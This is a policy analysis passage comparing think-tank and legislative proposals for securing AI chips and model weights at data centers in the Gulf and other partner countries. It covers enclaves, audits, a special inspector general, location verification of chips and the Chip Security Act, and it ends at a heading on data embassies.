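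Egan asks Washington to negotiate "proportionate security standards" with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil, but she doesn't say what they should be proportionate to. Her country profiles suggest that the volume of chips and the host's ties to China matter. Brazil allows Huawei in its 5G networks, and Egan thinks the company behind its largest AI project very probably has some Chinese customers. She therefore wants controls on large exports to Brazil, including measures to stop China from remotely using frontier-scale computing power there. For Saudi Arabia, where Huawei is the main 5G supplier, she leaves the volume and the safeguards to further talks. Her profile of India has no security terms, even though she notes that the country has enabled the smuggling of AI chips to Russia.

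Enforcement would be difficult with the staff and money BIS had. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024. Journalists found one shipment worth almost twice the $57 million that BIS spends on enforcement in a year. Egan wants more staff and chips that can prove their location, and she wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund further development of these chips. If the technology worked, Washington could safely approve larger exports. CNAS (2026) has since backed location verification again, as a way to keep scarce chips from unauthorized users. Inspectors would still have to visit the data centers, but Egan does not ask for a right of entry.

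### Frontier training and the Pine Gap model

Egan divides her six priority countries into three groups.

| Partners | Why she chose them | What they could host | Safeguards she names |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Enough energy and money to compete with the United States | Large data centers, but not enough to overtake the American lead | Site security, customer checks and barriers to diversion for the UAE; still to be negotiated for Saudi Arabia |
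| India, Brazil | Ambitious emerging economies that could move closer to China | Subfrontier computing | Limits on remote Chinese use for Brazil; none for India |
| Australia, United Kingdom | Closest allies, through the AUKUS defense partnership | Frontier training, in joint projects | US security standards |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies train the most advanced closed models in any of 18 allied countries. Egan would reduce the list to two. She argues that training can produce unexpected capabilities, some with military uses, and that only highly trusted partners should be present when that happens.

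Egan would look abroad for frontier training only if power shortages kept slowing construction in the United States. In Virginia, for example, new data centers wait four to seven years for a grid connection. The idea of looking abroad is still current, and *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) presents global partnerships as the solution. One of its authors directs Egan's program at CNAS.

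Of the two allies, Australia is the more likely site. The United Kingdom has expensive energy and slow permitting, so Egan mainly expects it to contribute researchers, experience in testing models, and lessons from its planning reforms. Australia has plenty of land and sun, but a training site needs steady power, so it would have to combine solar panels with large batteries.

Egan cites Pine Gap, a top-secret facility in the Australian desert near Alice Springs, as a precedent. The United States and Australia established it by treaty in 1966 for joint defense research in space. The US government maintains and operates it, and both Americans and Australians work there. Egan suggests that a similarly remote site, designed and protected to American security standards, could house frontier AI computing.

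A data center on this model could have its security terms in a treaty between governments, instead of in a company's export license as at the Abu Dhabi campus. The US government could run the site itself, so it would not need a foreign operator's permission to inspect it. Australian staff would let the host government see directly what happened inside, which may be one reason a government would accept a foreign-run site on its soil.

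Egan does not explain how to adapt Pine Gap to a commercial project. A training cluster would hold a private company's property. The company's engineers would need access, and its suppliers would bring in new chips every few years. The two governments would also have to agree on who vets the staff, which they could do in a treaty.

The division between training and other work also leaves a gap. A company could train its best model in Australia and later copy the weights to Abu Dhabi to serve customers there. A limit on the number of chips in the Gulf would not prevent this, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. To protect the finished model, the United States would need a separate rule about which weights may go to which country.

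### Enclaves that protect the host's data

Egan recommends confidential computing to protect the host country's data from the American cloud company. Many governments worry that American spies or courts could obtain data held by a US provider. With an enclave, the provider would have no readable copy to hand over. Egan thinks this would give governments less reason to buy a separate, non-American system. Her example is the cloud service Microsoft is developing with Core42 for the Abu Dhabi government.

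CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) develops the same argument. At least two American cloud companies already offer confidential computing at data centers in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. Confidential computing costs more than ordinary cloud service, so CNAS proposes using federal export financing to cover part of the difference for sensitive work in areas such as health and defense.

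The same kind of hardware can protect American weights from the host, but the arrangements around it would have to change.

| | Protecting the host's data | Protecting American weights |
|---|---|---|
| Possible thief | The American provider, or the US government acting through it | The local operator, or the host government acting through it |
| What the enclave hides | Questions, documents and records | The model's weights |
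| Who should hold the key | The host's agency, outside the provider's control | The American developer, in the United States |
| Who checks the attestation report | The host's agency | The developer |
| Where protection must reach | Every processor that handles the data, which for some work is only the main one | The AI chips and the links between them |
| Extra measures | Limits on what the provider can log | Limits on outgoing data, and guards the host does not control |

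One machine could protect both the model weights and the data. An enclave in Abu Dhabi would send its attestation report to a server in Virginia, which would release the key to the weights, and to a server run by an Emirati agency, which would release the key to the data. Both sides would have to approve the software and every update, so either could stop the service by refusing.

Because today's enclaves are weak against physical attacks, it matters who runs the server room. The weights are safer but the host's data are more exposed if an American company runs it, and the reverse is true if G42 does. A contract that required only "confidential computing" would not settle who runs the room.

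American-held keys may also worry the governments that Egan wants to reassure. According to CNAS, some of them fear that American technology companies have "kill switches". A key server in Virginia would give a US company something close to one, because the company could withhold the key the next time a machine restarted. An enclave that hides the host's data would not remove that fear.

For countries that insist on more control, CNAS suggests American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These need no key server because the weights are already public. But the developer gives up control, so CNAS would promote only models that have passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

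### Would the Gulf turn to China?

Egan expects critics to say that security terms could push the UAE and Saudi Arabia toward Chinese suppliers. She replies that China cannot meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone the Gulf's, and cites an estimate that Chinese hardware is at least four years behind. She concludes that the immediate risk of a complete switch is minimal, but that Washington should keep watching.

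Production estimates for 2026 support her view. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4 percent of that of Nvidia's chips. The table compares these figures with the reported Emirati quota of 500,000 chips a year, counting each chip as a GB200, equivalent in computing power to 2.5 H100s.

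| | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's estimated production in 2026 | 23 million |
| One year of the Emirati quota | 1.25 million |
| Huawei's estimated production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| G42's share of one year's quota | 250,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 bid to supply Egypt | About 1,000 |

Huawei could not fill the Emirati quota even if it sold the UAE every chip it made. Supplying G42's share alone would take more than a quarter of Huawei's output, and Chinese companies want those chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders and that Chinese factories can barely keep up.

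Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the company's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile should run out this year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei's computing output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, even under deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

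Small buyers have more choice. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei offered Egypt's government 2,008 chips in August 2026. The sale would be the first confirmed export of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, after approaches to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 produced no completed deal. In response, the US State Department started organizing a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for a $494 million government project despite an American warning, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Huawei may also bring Ascend chips to Latin America, which could give Brazil an alternative, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

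So Egan's reply holds for the Gulf's largest projects but not for an order of 2,000 chips, which Huawei can fill. This is a practical argument for proportionate standards, because a small government cluster that runs no closed American models poses less risk, and heavy security costs could make Huawei's offer more attractive.

American policy could also ease the Chinese chip shortage that Egan's reply depends on. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Approved chips do not always reach the buyer, but if most of these did, Chinese companies would need fewer Huawei chips, which would leave more for export.

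Countries can also depend on foreign technology for more than chips. Warner's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent were among the companies that announced investments in Saudi Arabia at a Riyadh technology conference. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) adds that powerful, cheap Chinese open models give Gulf states an option that American chip sales may not counter. A Saudi company could run such a model on Nvidia chips and still meet every security term in its license.

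Egan herself argues that many countries accepted inferior Chinese networks and data centers because the alternatives were too expensive or too complicated to get. By that reasoning, the United States could still lose customers by setting strict terms once China has chips to spare.

### Brookings' unanswered question

In its August 2026 paper, Brookings would set conditions according to who operates the site, what work the machines do, and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States. The same factors would determine which assets and workloads can go where. An American cloud company running a bank's software in Abu Dhabi could then face lighter terms than G42 would for hosting an unreleased model. Brookings also counts a developer's internal research as frontier work, even when the machines are only running a trained model, a case Egan's division does not address.

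Brookings groups the dangers under four headings:

- **Compromised assets.** Someone could steal the weights, sabotage the site, or secretly manipulate an AI system that customers rely on.
- **Foreign law.** The host has legal powers over the company and its data.
- **Dependency.** If much of America's AI computing moved to one region, the host governments could use it as leverage in a dispute, and moving it back would be slow and expensive.
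- **Physical attack.** Drones or missiles could destroy machines, or the power supply they need.

The main concern not covered by the proposals discussed so far is dependence on data centers abroad. Brookings compares it, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and warns that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend the sites. Enclaves, keys, audits and staff vetting would barely reduce this dependence. A limit on how much computing power a company may place in one country, like the AI Diffusion Rule's 7 percent cap, would help more.

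Brookings's points about foreign law apply even to close allies, so they are also relevant to Egan's plan for Australia. A treaty like the one for Pine Gap could settle some conflicts in advance, but a frontier site in Australia would still create dependency.

Brookings does not yet propose any security conditions. It plans to compare threats and policy options in a series of papers over nine months, until about May 2027. No further paper appears to have come out by early December 2026. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google's parent company is one of the largest builders of data centers.

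| Condition | Egan | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | Required for the UAE: strong cyber and physical standards, but no RAND level | Silent |
| Enclaves | Suggested, to protect the host's data | Silent |
| US-held keys | Silent | Silent |
| Audit rights | Silent: measures against diversion, but no right of entry | Silent |
| Staffing rules | Suggested for Australia, through the Pine Gap example; silent on the Gulf, except through the AI Diffusion Rule as a baseline | Silent |

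## Mulani and Fort's controls for Gulf sites

In *AI Oases*, Fort and Mulani (2025) call for regular outside audits and a record of what the machines are used for. Neither Egan nor Brookings says who may enter a foreign data center to check it. Nikhil Mulani runs Augur, a research firm that studies AI supply chains, and used to lead AI policy in a strategy office at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Kristina Fort is an AI governance researcher who also works for the Institute for Law and AI. They published the paper in July 2025 and later expanded it to cover the agreements Washington signed with the UAE and Saudi Arabia that November.

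Mulani and Fort favor building in the Gulf, which has the capital and energy that American developers need. But they describe the two Gulf partnerships as transactional and think either state might change its priorities if the United States seemed to be losing the AI race. They want the Commerce Department to require safeguards now, before the Gulf sites become powerful enough to weaken American leverage.

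### The building, the model and its use

The table lists the main controls as the paper summarizes them. The last column gives examples of what each could mean in practice.

| Area | Control | What it could mean on site |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Supplier vetting | Checking who owns the companies that provide servers, network equipment and maintenance |
| Building | Penetration tests | Paying outsiders to try to break into the network or the server rooms |
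| Building | Strict access limits | Giving each employee only the doors and systems that the job requires |
| Model | Security benchmarks | Passing a set test before development continues |
| Model | Encrypted storage of weights | Keeping every saved copy unreadable without a key |
| Use | Know-your-customer checks above a high computing threshold | Establishing who is behind a large rental and what it is for |

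Supplier vetting would be complicated in Abu Dhabi. Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, is heavily involved in building the campus. The state telecom company e&, which works with both Microsoft and Huawei, used to own 40 percent of Khazna. Fort and Mulani report that e& sold its stake to the Emirati fund MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake but remains a close partner. Checking Khazna's shareholders would no longer reveal e&, so the vetting would have to cover business partners too.

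A penetration test is useful only if the testers may attack the systems that matter, including the network that administrators use, and if someone can make the operator fix what they find. Access limits do not restrain the operator's own administrators if those administrators can change the permissions.

"Security benchmarks" could mean tests of how well a model resists misuse, or a standard for protecting its weights. Commerce would have to choose, and the strictness of the package would depend largely on its choice. Encrypted weights, access controls and penetration tests all belong to RAND's two lowest security levels, which are not meant to stop state attackers. If the benchmark were RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), it would add far more protection than the other controls.

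### Encrypted on disk, readable in use

Mulani and Fort ask for encrypted storage, which protects saved copies of the model weights but not the readable copies in a running machine. A commercial service runs day and night, so some readable copies would exist almost all the time.

Protecting those copies would require an enclave or something similar, which Mulani and Fort's summary does not mention. The summary also does not specify who should hold the key, so an operator such as G42 could keep it in the same building as the weights.

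Mulani and Fort list encrypted storage among their controls for model development and testing. Commerce would need to make clear that the requirement also covers finished models, such as those trained in Texas and copied to the Gulf to serve customers. Otherwise the operator of a site that does no development could argue that the rule did not apply there.

### Why they single out audits and usage tracking

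Mulani and Fort consider regular third-party audits and tracking of customers' use particularly valuable. These controls would help the United States keep "knowledge, oversight and veto power" over what the UAE and Saudi Arabia do with the machines. Both governments already use digital systems to control their populations. The UAE has the Falcon Eye and Oyoon video surveillance systems, and Saudi Arabia has Absher, a platform that reinforces men's control over women's movements. The governments could use the new data centers to develop and run specialized AI that helps expand such systems.

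This differs from diversion or theft because the host would be using legally bought chips in its own country, on its own residents. Counting the chips would not detect this use, and the customer's identity would already be known.

Customer checks with a high computing threshold are poorly suited to catching surveillance, which can use much less computing than a very large training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) borrowed the idea of customer checks from banking, partly to warn governments of sudden advances in AI, which requires a threshold that catches very large training runs.

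If Commerce set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure BIS used in 2025 to define controlled models, a police force could rent 1,000 H100s for about eight years before the rule required anyone to ask what it was doing with them. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and in practice might achieve 40 percent of that, so 1,000 of them would reach about 1 percent of the threshold in a month.

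To catch such uses, the operator would have to record the purpose of all government work, whatever its size. An auditor could then compare the stated purpose with contracts, invoices and usage logs. These checks would still miss a ministry that trained a face-recognition model on the campus and then ran it on older chips in a police building.

Mulani and Fort also want the Defense Department to set up a program with both Gulf states for sharing information about AI, which could help with the largest projects. The information might include planned training runs. A developer would report when a run starts and ends, how much computing it should need, what kind of data it uses and what the model should be able to do. If an auditor found that a run had used three times the declared computing, the auditor would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

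Washington could learn from an audit what has happened at a site, but a veto requires the power to stop a project, and Fort and Mulani do not explain where that power would come from. An American cloud company could cancel a customer's contract, but only at a site it runs. The US cannot currently stop the Emirati government by refusing a license, because the July 2026 rule exempts that government from the license requirement. Washington would first have to withdraw the exemption, which would be a drastic response to one objectionable project.

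### Whether a host would agree

Gulf governments already accept some American control. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that many of their projects depend on continuing American approval, and that storing data locally does not necessarily put it beyond the legal reach of the foreign company that operates the site. An annual visit to count chips and test the locks would add only modestly to that control.

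A Gulf state would find a veto over its own work much harder to accept. The UAE, for example, plans to use AI to recommend changes to its laws, drawing on data from its courts and government services. An American auditor who checked what the government was running could come close to seeing confidential court records, even though this use is unrelated to surveillance.

Both countries could also turn to Chinese suppliers for such work. The Washington Institute, a think tank, describes a set of Saudi deals with Chinese companies around September 2026, including a partnership between the telecom company Mobily and BytePlus to build cloud infrastructure. It concludes that Riyadh wants to join the global AI industry while keeping the parts that give it the most leverage, including infrastructure. Soliman argues that the Gulf states could pursue their AI ambitions without Washington, although working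 with Beijing would take longer and be more complex. A surveillance project is small enough for Chinese suppliers to equip, so an American veto might only move it to another data center.

The hosts would therefore probably accept audits of chips, security and commercial customers more readily than audits of government work. Washington could still ban surveillance work at sites that American companies operate, where it can enforce the ban through those companies.

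### What an auditor needs in order to enter

A private auditor can enter a site under a contract with the operator, and Commerce can require such a contract as a condition of approval. The 2025 annex took this approach by requiring a yearly outside assessment. But the contract would not bind the host country's police or immigration service, which could keep the auditor out of the building or the country. American officials have no power to search premises in another country, so they need the host government's consent.

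An agreement between the two governments would be the firmest basis for audits. It would have to settle how much notice auditors give, whether they may bring their own equipment, and whether they may take copies of records out of the country. Auditors would also need protection from prosecution, since a report on a government's computing could count as revealing state secrets.

Saudi Arabia might be able to put such terms into the rules of its special economic zone for cloud computing. King & Spalding's *From Sand to Silicon* describes the zone as having its own legal framework and exemptions from several general commercial laws. The government created these exemptions to benefit the companies it licenses there. It could also require those companies to admit auditors, if it were willing to burden investors it is trying to attract.

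The agreement should also specify who owns the audit report. In January 2013, the US aid agency USAID refused to give an American watchdog copies of assessments of Afghan ministries, even though USAID had paid for them. USAID said the assessments belonged to the Afghan government and couldn't be shared without its written consent, according to POGO's *SIGAR and USAID Clash Over Access to Afghan Assessments*. A Gulf operator could make the same argument about an audit of its data center.

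### The Special Inspector General

In the expanded version of their paper, Fort and Mulani ask Congress to create a Special Inspector General for international technology partnerships. This inspector general would track money and equipment across agencies and borders, whereas ordinary ones investigate a single department, and could compel documents and testimony from private contractors and foreign partners. Congress would establish the office in the annual defense bill, fund it for several years at a time and have it report directly to the relevant committees.

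Fort and Mulani make the proposal in their discussion of conflicts of interest. They say that the Trump administration faces several potential conflicts in its dealings with the two Gulf states, and that an inspector inside the Commerce Department might hesitate to pursue them.

The powers Mulani and Fort want are unusual. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023), most inspectors general can demand documents but cannot force anyone to testify. The few that can have mostly faced restrictions. The inspector general for veterans' affairs, for example, had to give the Attorney General ten days' notice, and the Attorney General could block a subpoena that would interfere with an ongoing investigation. The House passed a bill to give more inspectors general this power, but Congress left it out of the 2023 defense act.

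A subpoena works only if a court can punish someone for ignoring it. An American court can generally order Microsoft to produce records it controls in Abu Dhabi, although local law may forbid their release. A Gulf partner with no staff, assets or business in the United States could ignore such an order. Foreign governments are also largely immune from American courts, which matters when the partner is a ministry or state fund.

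Writing "foreign partners" into the law would not change any of this. It would be more practical to make each company agree, before it receives chips, to answer the inspector's requests and to name a representative in the United States who can receive them. A refusal would break the terms of the approval, and BIS could stop further shipments without going to court.

### What happened in Afghanistan

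One of Mulani and Fort's models is the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created in 2008 to oversee American spending there. No department could cancel its investigations. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) counts 171 criminal convictions and says agencies carried out 73 percent of its nearly 1,500 recommendations.

SIGAR's record against foreigners was much weaker. It could not prosecute anyone in Afghan courts, and Afghan prosecutors often refused to take cases against well-connected people. SIGAR also struggled to get usable records from Afghan companies and banks. More sophisticated suspects kept their money in countries unlikely to help American financial investigators, and the report names the UAE as one of them.

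The same report describes a trucking contractor who had defrauded the United States of more than $70 million. SIGAR obtained a court order in Washington to seize his Afghan bank accounts, but by the time the Afghan attorney general acted, most of the money had gone to banks in Dubai and elsewhere. SIGAR then served warrants on New York banks that handled transactions for the foreign banks, and recovered $25 million. An inspector in the Gulf would likewise achieve the most by going through companies with a presence in America, such as Nvidia and the large cloud providers.

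SIGAR also used a penalty that did not depend on a foreign court. It referred 1,076 people and companies to American agencies for exclusion from government contracts, and most referrals led to a suspension or a ban. The equivalent for a data center operator would be removal from the list of approved chip buyers.

A dispute with the International Development Law Organization (IDLO), which trained Afghan justice officials, shows why oversight terms should be set in advance. The State Department had awarded IDLO almost $50 million without proper oversight provisions. SIGAR complained that IDLO then refused to comply fully with requests about its budget and structure. IDLO disputed this, saying it had met investigators in Kabul and Rome and supplied written information. SIGAR was later able to examine IDLO's spending under newer agreements, and its *Department of State's Supporting Access to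 Justice in Afghanistan Programs* (2021) questioned $2.3 million of the costs.

American officials were sometimes the obstacle to oversight in Afghanistan. In 2013 the deputy US ambassador in Kabul told a Justice Department official to drop an investigation into the Afghan president's brother and the first vice president, who had links to a bank fraud of nearly $1 billion. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) could not compel former employees of a Pentagon task force to speak to its investigators, according to Federal News Network. SIGAR told Congress in June that the State Department and USAID had stopped cooperating after more than a decade (SIGAR, 2022). Power to compel testimony would have helped with the former employees, but not with embassy officials who wanted to protect relations with the Afghan government. American companies have far more money at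 stake in Washington's relationships in the Gulf.

The Afghan model also needs a different legal basis. SIGAR had authority over projects because American taxpayers paid for them, whereas Gulf investors are paying for much of the Abu Dhabi campus. Congress would have to base the new inspector's authority on the exported chips or the US government's approvals, and decide how long the office should last. SIGAR closed on January 31, 2026, according to the Modern War Institute's *The SIGAR Project*, but a data center may receive new chips for decades.

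### Grades

The grades apply to the controls as Fort and Mulani summarize them. Most controls are graded as required because they write that Commerce "should require" the safeguards.

| Condition | Grade | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | Required | Security benchmarks and encrypted storage, but no named RAND level |
| Enclaves | Silent | Encryption covers stored weights |
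| US-held keys | Silent | No rule on who holds the keys |
| Audit rights | Required | Regular third-party audits and a Special Inspector General, but no stated right of entry |
| Staffing rules | Required | Strict access limits, but no stated screening or nationality rule |

The staffing grade is generous, since access limits are not background checks.

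## Proposals built on published rules, penalties and legal status

An audit achieves little if the operator did not know the rules in advance or faces no penalty for breaking them. Three think tanks have focused on rules and penalties and said much less about protecting model weights. Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would put some data centers in the country under foreign law.

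### Four options from 2024

*Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley, 2024) sets out four export policies for the region, from the most permissive to the most restrictive. The Washington Institute paper came out in November 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf announcements.

| Export policy | What the buyer must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | Nothing | Adversaries could get American technology |
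| License, normally granted | Promise to protect the technology | Nothing in the process enforces the promise |
| License, normally refused | Meet specific security standards and accept continuous checks, possibly with a cap on chips | Some buyers would see an infringement of their sovereignty and might turn to China |
| Ban | Buyers get no advanced chips | Buyers would almost certainly turn to China |

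Dent and Rumley preferred the third option if the buyer's government would cooperate. Two months later, the AI Diffusion Rule came close to that option, with detailed standards and a cap for operators from the Gulf.

Dent and Rumley asked Washington for explicit cybersecurity standards but did not write any. They came closest in describing how G42 prepared for its first Nvidia H100s in 2024. The company built new data centers with Western hardware and stripped parts with Chinese ties out of older ones. It installed "military-grade encryption", banned Chinese nationals from the new buildings, and hired US government contractors to inspect the defenses. Dent and Rumley expected this to become the model for other countries. These measures address Chinese access but do not specify who holds the encryption keys or what would stop the Emirati government from using them.

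Their other ideas concern procedure. One is a "trusted entity" list of companies that meet American standards and can skip licensing as long as they keep passing checks. The July 2026 rule for the UAE also uses a list. Another is to consult Congress before a deal, as the government does before large foreign arms sales. They suggested this after seeing two House committees demand an intelligence review of G42's ties to China three months after Microsoft announced its investment in the company.

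Congress may soon get a stronger version of that. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill mainly about chip sales to China, would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for some other advanced-chip sales, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This power would have little effect on sales to buyers that no longer need a license.

### The case for publishing the terms

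When the Commerce Department authorized chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish those requirements. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in a January 2026 memo that the department should publish them.

His main reason is that companies need to know the security standards before they invest. The 35,000 chips authorized for each company would fill about 7 percent of a 1-gigawatt site, which needs roughly 500,000. A company deciding whether to build the rest has to design the walls, network and guard posts before it applies for more chips, and it may have to rebuild if it learns the standards afterward. Public standards would also hold every trusted partner to the same rules on site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries.

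The Middle East Institute memo also asks for a fixed period between approval and delivery. Newer AI chips soon overtake existing ones, so a data hall left empty while officials deliberate earns a lower return. Soliman sees the Gulf approvals as a template that East Africa and South Asia could reuse. That would work only if other governments could read the terms.

He does not discuss whether publication would help attackers. Dent and Rumley come closer to recommending a limit on what is published. They propose a declassified fact sheet and "frank conversations behind closed doors" with companies and foreign partners, but their stated purpose is to win the companies' support.

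The risk of publishing security requirements depends on how detailed they are. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a site must meet FedRAMP High, which is a public standard. The 15-minute response time in the 2025 annex is more useful to an intruder, and a guard schedule would be more useful still. Commerce could publish the standard and keep each site's plan confidential, as it would have done under the annex.

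A single public standard also makes it harder for officials to ask more of one host than another, which Egan's "proportionate" standards would require. Commerce could publish several tiers, but then it would have to tell some partners publicly that it trusts them less.

### Fewer chips after each diversion

In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a paper for the New Lines Institute, another Washington think tank, Hannan Hussain (2026) proposes responding to breaches by tying the size of future shipments to the UAE's record on diversion. He favors large exports, which he hopes will encourage Emirati investment in American data centers, and he wants Washington to limit its restrictions on the UAE.

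The scheme has two parts, "frequency" and "timing". Under "frequency", American officials would count suspected diversions to China and raise or lower the volume of later shipments based on that count. Under "timing", they would share regular intelligence assessments early enough for the Emirati authorities to respond. The assessments should also distinguish the smuggling of American chips from legitimate Emirati dealings with China in older chips.

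Suppose the UAE receives its reported quota of 500,000 chips a year in four equal quarterly shipments, starting in January. In late April, American intelligence traces 2,000 chips from the January shipment to China. The April shipment has already left, so Washington cannot reduce deliveries until July. In May, it shares its findings with the Emirati authorities, who then have several weeks to find the seller or show that the chips were old Huawei products that the seller was free to trade.

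If they can do neither, Washington cuts the July shipment, but Hussain gives no thresholds or scale of penalties. Withholding 2,000 chips, the number lost, would reduce the shipment by 1.6 percent, which a government might hardly notice. Halving the shipment would withhold 62,500 chips, about 31 times the loss. Officials would also have to choose between counting incidents and counting chips, because twenty thefts of 50 chips each would be more incidents than one theft of 2,000 but half the loss.

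It would be fairer to reduce only the quota share of the company that lost the chips, since most of the national quota is for American firms.

The larger problem is that the number of known diversions depends on how thoroughly anyone looks for them. Hussain proposes that the UAE report on the status of its chips with each shipment, and that both governments openly agree to use trackers, which the United States has reportedly been hiding in some shipments. He also relies on the UAE's export control system, the only one in the Gulf for goods with both civilian and military uses, and argues that it would spare the United States the cost of ensuring compliance. Yet he describes the UAE as a key transshipment point for AI chips smuggled to China, which suggests that the system has missed a good deal of smuggling.

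Honestly reporting a diversion would also directly reduce the UAE's shipment. To give the UAE a reason to report diversions, the United States would need to punish those it discovered itself much more severely than those the UAE reported. Hussain does not make that distinction.

Spot checks would help reveal missing chips. If an inspector asked to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number from the 125,000 in the January shipment, the chance of finding at least one of the 2,000 missing would be about 80 percent. With 300 chips, it would be 99 percent. Informants could also help. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill under which BIS would reward people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

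### Finding a chip from a distance

Large-scale smuggling has made location verification a key proposal for enforcing export controls, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. The best-known method, which BIS suggested in 2025, times a chip's reply to a nearby server.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 1 millisecond is no more than 100 kilometers away. China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a round trip between a server in the Emirates and a chip in China would take at least 20 milliseconds.

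CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen, but a chip that G42 moved to a government laboratory across town would still pass the check. The method also can't detect remote use by barred customers.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also promised to apply the Commerce Department's new remote access rules to GPU servers worldwide. The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to *Nvidia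 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Nvidia's requirement covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, under 2 percent of the company's estimated production this year. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. A supplier's rule also has a weakness, because Nvidia would have to punish its own customers to enforce it.

### The Chip Security Act

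The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and it later passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

Later versions are looser. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts several kinds of proof:

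- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it has kept continuous and secure control of the chips
- location checks with a trusted server
- other mechanisms the Commerce Secretary chooses.

Microsoft could use the second option for its own machines in Abu Dhabi. G42 could not, unless an American company took it over.

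*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the committee passed in March 2026, which gives Commerce a year and requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, rightly notes that the bill requires "periodic" audits but not surprise visits, so an operator could prepare for each one. The requirement covers any listed chip that goes abroad, so it would appear to apply to G42's chips even while G42 needs no license.

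The chip industry has fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

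The better objection is that attackers could exploit the location feature itself, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns. Supporters reply in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism", which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the fear of a deliberate off switch but not of ordinary bugs. Software that only signs a reply to a timing signal would give attackers less to exploit than software that also collects data from the whole server.

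As of December 5, 2026, the bill is close to becoming law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defense bill would include it. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed and expects the text of the defense bill within days.

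An amendment that Huizenga (2026) drafted in June for the House defense bill begins with a study of ways to verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted or accessed". The March text, as Rehman quotes it, mentions only diversion. If "accessed" stays in the bill and covers remote use, Commerce would have to look for ways to detect use by barred customers as well as diverted chips.

### Data embassies

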